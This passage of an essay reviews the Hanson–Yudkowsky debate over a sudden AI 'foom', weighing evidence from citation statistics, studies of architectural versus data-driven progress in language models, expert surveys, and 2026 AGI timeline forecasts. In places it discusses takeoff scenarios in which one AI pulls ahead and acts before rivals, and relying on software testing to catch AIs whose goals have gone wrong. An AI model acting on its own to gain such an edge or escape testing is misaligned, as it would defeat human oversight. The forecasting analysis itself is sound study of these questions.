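Even in ordinary science, citations are distributed quite unequally. In *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals*, Chatterjee, Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2014) measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches one if a single paper has them all. The coefficient was about 0.66 for papers from one institution and 0.58 for papers in one journal. If citations followed an exactly lognormal distribution, a coefficient of 0.66 would mean that the top tenth of papers get about half the citations and the top hundredth about a sixth. But in a large field, even the top hundredth includes many papers by many groups.

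Hanson didn't run the comparison for machine learning, and nobody else seems to have published one.

The result might still be hard to interpret. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested the common curve on a large scale and found that many fields were fairly similar but quite a few were exceptions. A deviation in machine learning therefore wouldn't be unusual. Citations also depend on how news of a paper travels. Golosovsky (2020), in *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation*, compares this to viral spread and finds that it differs between disciplines. A fashionable field could look lumpy just because its researchers all cite the same few famous papers.

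Hanson acknowledged that the opposite error is also possible, because citations might follow an advance's rank within its field and ignore its size. The best paper of the year would then collect about the same share of citations whether it was a slight improvement or a revolution, and every field would have the same curve. He thought this unlikely and wanted to see evidence for it. One of his readers raised a different problem, that research can advance in small steps while the ability it produces arrives all at once. The reader's example was the first nuclear bomb. Each of the many improvements behind it added nothing to the largest explosion anyone could make, until together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

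### What language models did to the argument

Hanson revisited the debate in *Foom Update*, when large language models were impressive demonstrations with little commercial use. He observed that relatively simple architectures, trained on very large datasets, now performed well on many kinds of tasks. To him this suggested "a substantial influence of architecture", though not obviously a larger one than in most earlier AI systems. He also noted that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, and took this as weak evidence against one system pulling far ahead. His remark that the new systems did basically no self-improvement is less accurate now that AI laboratories use coding agents heavily in their own research.

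Both men can find support in language models. Yudkowsky expected a general method that could learn across many subjects without people building a module for each, and language models are much closer to that than to Cyc. They are also evidence against Hanson's claim that there is no one place to improve intelligence, because a better training method or a better collection of text can improve a model's translation, programming and arithmetic together.

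Hanson wrote in 2011 that the abilities of future superintelligences would come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources". That describes a language model rather well. Its design fits in a short document, but the design can do nothing until training on an enormous amount of human writing has set billions of adjustable numbers. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* therefore concludes that Hanson was right about computing power, and also right to predict that AI designs would converge and become easy to share.

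Lenat also turned out to be half right, in that knowledge was a bottleneck, but typing it in was the wrong way to supply it. Most of the text was on the public internet, so the cultural inheritance that set humans apart from other primates became available to every laboratory at about the same time.

### How much came from a few innovations

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace where the gains in language models came from. According to an earlier estimate, training efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, so a developer in 2023 needed 1/22,000 as much computation to reach the same performance. The researchers trained small models, removed or replaced one component at a time, and measured how much extra computation each change required.

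Most individual changes gave less than a twofold improvement. Their gains also overlapped, so all the changes together improved on the older design 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

The researchers found the big gains when they compared how whole designs respond to more computation. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one step at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, lets a model relate all the words in a passage to one another directly. If the avoidable part of a model's error falls with computation *C* as *aC^(−α)* for the old design and *bC^(−β)* for the new one, then switching saves computation by a factor proportional to *C^(1 − α/β)*. When the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every size. Gundlach and colleagues found a larger exponent for the Transformer, so its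 advantage grows as models get larger.

Extending these curves to the training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

| Innovation | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

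The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times their total. Even if many small innovations explain the whole difference, the Transformer still accounts for about 59% of that estimate on a log scale. This is a serious problem for Hanson's view that architecture matters only modestly, which he repeated in *The Age of Em* a year before the Transformer appeared.

These figures are shaky, however. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of computation, because the pattern might not hold over that range. The LSTM might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning it as they have the Transformer.

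If the finding holds, it also weakens the case for the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario. At the smallest scale tested, all the innovations together produce less than a 100-fold gain, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes. A project needs a great deal of computing power to get the full benefit of the Transformer, and may need a lot just to notice that it is better. Most of the progress can therefore come from one insight and still arrive gradually. Google didn't suddenly outgrow anyone by inventing the Transformer. It published the design, and the gains arrived over several years as many laboratories built larger models.

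*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme version of this with the formula *C = min(A, T) · T*, where *C* is now capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computation used in training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until someone obtains more computing power, so automated researchers could make a major discovery and still have to wait for chips to benefit from it. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were working at large scale. In that case, a laboratory short of chips might look for and find algorithms that work well at smaller scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale-dependent algorithms could support an argument for or against a software-driven explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

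Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data, which is closer to what Hanson means by content. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, filled some of this gap. They took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. The two improvements were mostly independent, so either was useful without the other.

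These results can both be right, because Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and so left the largest change in architecture out of their comparison. Together, the two studies suggest one big architectural advance followed by years in which better content mattered more. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may help small models most, and that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

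Some of the gain from data may also be narrower than it looks. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Qwen3, a recent model trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and quiz questions, with the older Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 would probably do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those. Developers have partly learned to train models on data that raises their test scores.

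### A simple method nobody has found

All these measurements concern existing methods. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the decisive one is still missing. He thinks intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack, and offers the human brain as proof that it exists. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is in his view more or less one learning method repeated across its surface. With that same design, people later invented farming, science and computers, none of which evolution had prepared them for.

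From this he estimates that once the new method does anything impressive, it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He also thinks that training a system of human ability might take a single gaming graphics card. The whole jump could, by his estimate, last from almost no time to two years, and it wouldn't depend on the AI improving itself.

One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but argues that wheeled suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions could have come earlier. He expects language models to help find the missing method only in the way that search engines and programming tools do.

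A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that language models have a simple core too. Someone could explain it in 30 pages, yet getting from the idea to today's systems took many years. Developers might also combine a new method with existing language models, which would make the change less abrupt. The replies included an estimate of about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any larger group got there.

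Byrnes's argument from the brain is good evidence that better learning methods exist, but much weaker evidence about how long they take to perfect. The brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and there is no record of which steps were hard. The low cost he predicts would also help imitators, and he expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such a system once the method is known. The first team could then stay ahead only by keeping the method secret or by having an AI that acts before anyone else can build one. Byrnes thinks superintelligence might well arrive while its developers are still testing it.

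## Estimates of how long human-level AI would take

Hanson thought human-level software was very far away, mainly because of what AI researchers told him about their own fields. He started asking them in August 2012, after a conference on probability in AI. The demonstration that most impressed him at the conference was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated about 27% of its sentences true, and 8% as describing something important in the video. He thought this was good for such a hard problem, though the field still had a long way to go.

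Hanson asked people with about twenty years in a field how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance from where it started to human-level ability. This share is the field's fractional progress. He also asked whether progress had sped up. His own answer, for the areas he knew best, was 5 to 10% with no noticeable acceleration, and a few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

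By 2017 Hanson had answers from about fifteen people, most of whom he had met at events such as the Singularity Summit, a National Science Foundation workshop and several closed academic meetings. He asked about each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, to avoid the bias of defining a field in hindsight around whatever had gone well.

| Field | Respondent | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at the same speed |
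|---|---|---|---|
| Human-understandable explanation | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | past human level before the period began | none |

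The last column is calculated from the one before it. A field that covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years has *1 − f* left, so at the same rate it needs another *20(1 − f)/f* years. Most of the answers were 5 or 10%, which gives 380 or 180 years. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that half of AI's subfields would need about two to four centuries to reach human level at this rate. He expected a broadly capable AI to take even longer, because it would probably need human-level ability in most subfields.

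### Weak points in the extrapolation

Small differences between answers produce large differences in the estimated dates. Cardie and Kautz both judged language processing, and their answers of 20% and 10% lead to dates for human-level ability that are a century apart. Most fields had only one respondent, and Hanson asked only people he happened to meet.

It is also unclear what would count as human-level ability. Husfeldt's field was explanation that people can understand. Language models can now produce readable explanations of almost anything, but a model's explanation of its own answer may have little to do with how it reached that answer. So the field has either come most of the way to human level since 2017 or hardly moved, depending on which kind of explanation Husfeldt meant.

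To combine the fields into one date, AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level, which gives 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's data. This matches an answer of 5% in 2012, which implies 380 more years, eight of which had passed by 2020. Waiting for the slowest field would take about 4,000 years. AI Impacts also warns that some important subfields may not exist yet. Hanson's rule about old definitions doesn't help with that problem, because a new method can come from outside a field and improve several fields together, as language models did.

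The assumption of constant speed is probably the estimate's most serious weakness. Of the nine people who addressed acceleration in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), four thought progress was speeding up, three saw no change and two thought it was slowing down. The survey's summary line, which lists only one respondent as noticing acceleration, is outdated. Nobody reported acceleration in 2012, but three of the four who answered from 2015 onwards did, and all three placed it within the previous five years, when neural networks were becoming dominant in much of AI.

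Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years. At the same average speed, it would need another 380 years to cover the rest. If its speed doubled over those twenty years and keeps doubling every twenty years, it would need another 68. If its speed has been doubling every ten years and continues to, it would need another 39.

Growth in computing power is another reason to doubt a constant rate of progress. If computing power grew a thousandfold during the twenty years the experts had in mind, 380 more years at the same pace would bring nineteen more thousandfold increases, or a factor of 10^57. No computer on Earth could come close to that, and evolution produced human brains with far less. It seems more plausible that the experts' percentages rise slowly at first and quickly near the end.

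For example, savings that double every ten years take a century to grow 1,024-fold. After fifty years, they have made only 3% of the total gain. A forecast that assumed the same average gain per year from then on would predict another 1,600 years, although only fifty remain.

### A larger survey with shorter estimates

In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers much the same question, but covering the time each had worked in their area. Extrapolating from 107 answers gave a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey. Two thirds of respondents said progress was accelerating.

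Hanson suggested that experience might explain the gap, because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Experience explains part of the gap. AI Impacts found a median of 24 years among researchers with less than ten years' experience, 86 among those with at least ten, and 142 among those with at least twenty, though the last group had only eight people. Veterans may be better at recognising when promising progress won't last. But newer researchers had worked only through the recent, faster years, so acceleration alone could produce the same pattern.

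Even 142 years is less than half of 372. Some of the remaining gap may come from the choice of fields, since the 2016 survey covered only machine learning and included nobody from analogical reasoning or knowledge representation.

The larger survey also has inconsistencies. People who answered for machine learning as a whole implied that it would take 32 years to reach human level, while people who answered for a narrow speciality implied 44, although the whole field can hardly reach human level before its parts. When AI Impacts asked directly for the date by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 2056, the same year that the extrapolation gave. This agreement may be partly luck, because other ways of asking produced less consistent answers.

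### The record of past growth

Hanson calls the survey calculation an outside view, meaning a forecast based on similar past cases rather than a model of the case at hand. His second outside view relies on the three past jumps in the growth rate of the world economy. He restated it in 2023 in "AI Risk, Again", reprinted in *Our Future*, an online collection of his posts.

Hanson argues that the world economy's doubling time has stayed fairly steady between jumps in growth because almost every innovation is tiny compared with the whole economy. He considers AI the most likely cause of the next jump, partly because a fully automated factory could already double its capacity in a few months. Another jump might follow within a year or two. He expects the transition to take a decade, which he thinks is plenty of time for ordinary software testing to catch AIs whose goals have gone wrong.

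Hanson reconciles centuries of slow research with an economy that doubles every month by counting economic doublings instead of years. At today's pace, the economy would double twenty times in three centuries. If brain emulations arrived after ten of those doublings and the economy then doubled monthly, the remaining ten would take ten months. The survey's estimate of centuries therefore holds in calendar time only if nothing else transforms the economy first. Counting this way also ties AI progress to growth in resources, which makes it harder for Hanson to explain away the implausible amount of computing power.

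Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's fears about AI, objects in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that nobody has given a rule for when a trend in past economic growth applies. He imagines someone asking whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity. The blast would change the economy in minutes, far faster than any past transition, but people would estimate the death toll by working out what the bomb does, not by consulting the growth record. Shapira suspects that people always have to reason about causes first, and use the trend only if it roughly agrees with that reasoning.

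He is right that the record can't show which events belong in it. A reply to his post fairly pointed out that he gave no other basis for estimating how fast the change would be. Someone can know that a powerful AI could be dangerous without knowing whether it would take a week or ten years to develop.

The small number of cases is a more basic problem. *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a reply to Hanson on LessWrong, argues that anyone who predicts a fourth transition from three should expect massive errors, unless a simple model explains all three. On this evidence, Hanson's estimate of a decade could easily be a year or a century instead, and his confidence in software testing depends on it being longer than a year.

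*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets the terms of a bet on whether a jump in growth is near. William MacAskill and two others win $240,000 if inflation-adjusted American output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise they pay $60,000 to the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. Growth of 15% a year would double output in about five years, which is extraordinary for a rich country but far slower than the growth Hanson expects after the transition.

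### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Recent forecasts put human-level AI much earlier than Hanson did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

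The 2050 date excludes cases where the panel never agrees, so an expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%. That still differs greatly from a forecast of at least a century of further work at the 2012 pace.

Experts have also tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, AI researchers in 2022 expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Their median date for "high-level machine intelligence" moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had been somewhat more accurate,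 and the heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test for forecasts about decades, but these errors suggest that experts' estimates of how far AI is from human level deserve less trust than Hanson gave them.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about AI models' time horizons, which the evaluation group METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on April 20, the best horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

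The median expert also gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings beyond the May figure, so a horizon that doubled just once a year would reach it in autumn 2027.

METR's benchmark consists of software tasks, which are less messy than most jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it so far are rather odd experiments, such as vending-machine simulators and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

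Hanson judges AI progress by how much paid human work machines have taken over. In his 2022 post on foom, he described advanced general AI as "still a long way off" and the new systems as far from displacing people in any substantial fraction of their tasks. When he debated Shapira in 2024, he thought human-level AI could take a hundred years, which is shorter than the two to four centuries in *The Age of Em* but not a major change in his view. Impressive demonstrations have little effect on his measure. However, it can give late warning, because a system that does four fifths of a job may replace hardly anyone until it can do the rest.

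Hanson also offered a bet of $5,000 against $100 that AI would not have full human-level common sense by July 23, 2026. Those stakes suit someone who puts the chance below 2%. The writer Calum Chace says in *common-sense, Einstein* that the bet arose from a passage in his book *The Economic Singularity*. The passage was about a forecast by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machines would show common sense within a decade. The bet's deadline has passed, and who won depends heavily on how "full" is interpreted. Today's models show a good deal of common sense but also make mistakes that few adults would.

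Physical work explains some of the difference between Hanson's estimates and the recent forecasts. A system could meet the panel's definition of AGI without being able to load a dishwasher. Hanson's survey did include physical skills, and the answers about them were among the lowest, at under 1% for grasping and 5% for robotics generally. But both roboticists had noticed progress accelerating, so a forecast that assumes constant speed is doubtful for their fields too.

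### What an earlier date would change

Human-level AI could arrive a century sooner than Hanson expected without any project pulling far ahead of the others. If several laboratories reached it a few months apart in 2030, his date would be badly wrong, but his argument against foom could still be right. AI could also take until 2300 to reach human level and then foom.

The date matters more for his advice to put off most work on AI risk. In a post in *Our Future*, Hanson says it is very early for such work, since he had estimated that human-level AI was several centuries away without brain emulations. Waiting is much harder to defend if human-level AI is only twenty years away, even if foom is unlikely, because society would also have less time to learn to control AIs owned by many firms.

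Hanson's belief that intelligence needs a great many separately improved parts supports both a late arrival of human-level AI and gradual progress, so the date is indirectly connected to foom. If human-level AI comes early because one general method improves most fields together, his date will be wrong and that belief will be less plausible. If it comes early because thousands of firms spend far more than he expected on chips, data and small refinements, only the date will be wrong.
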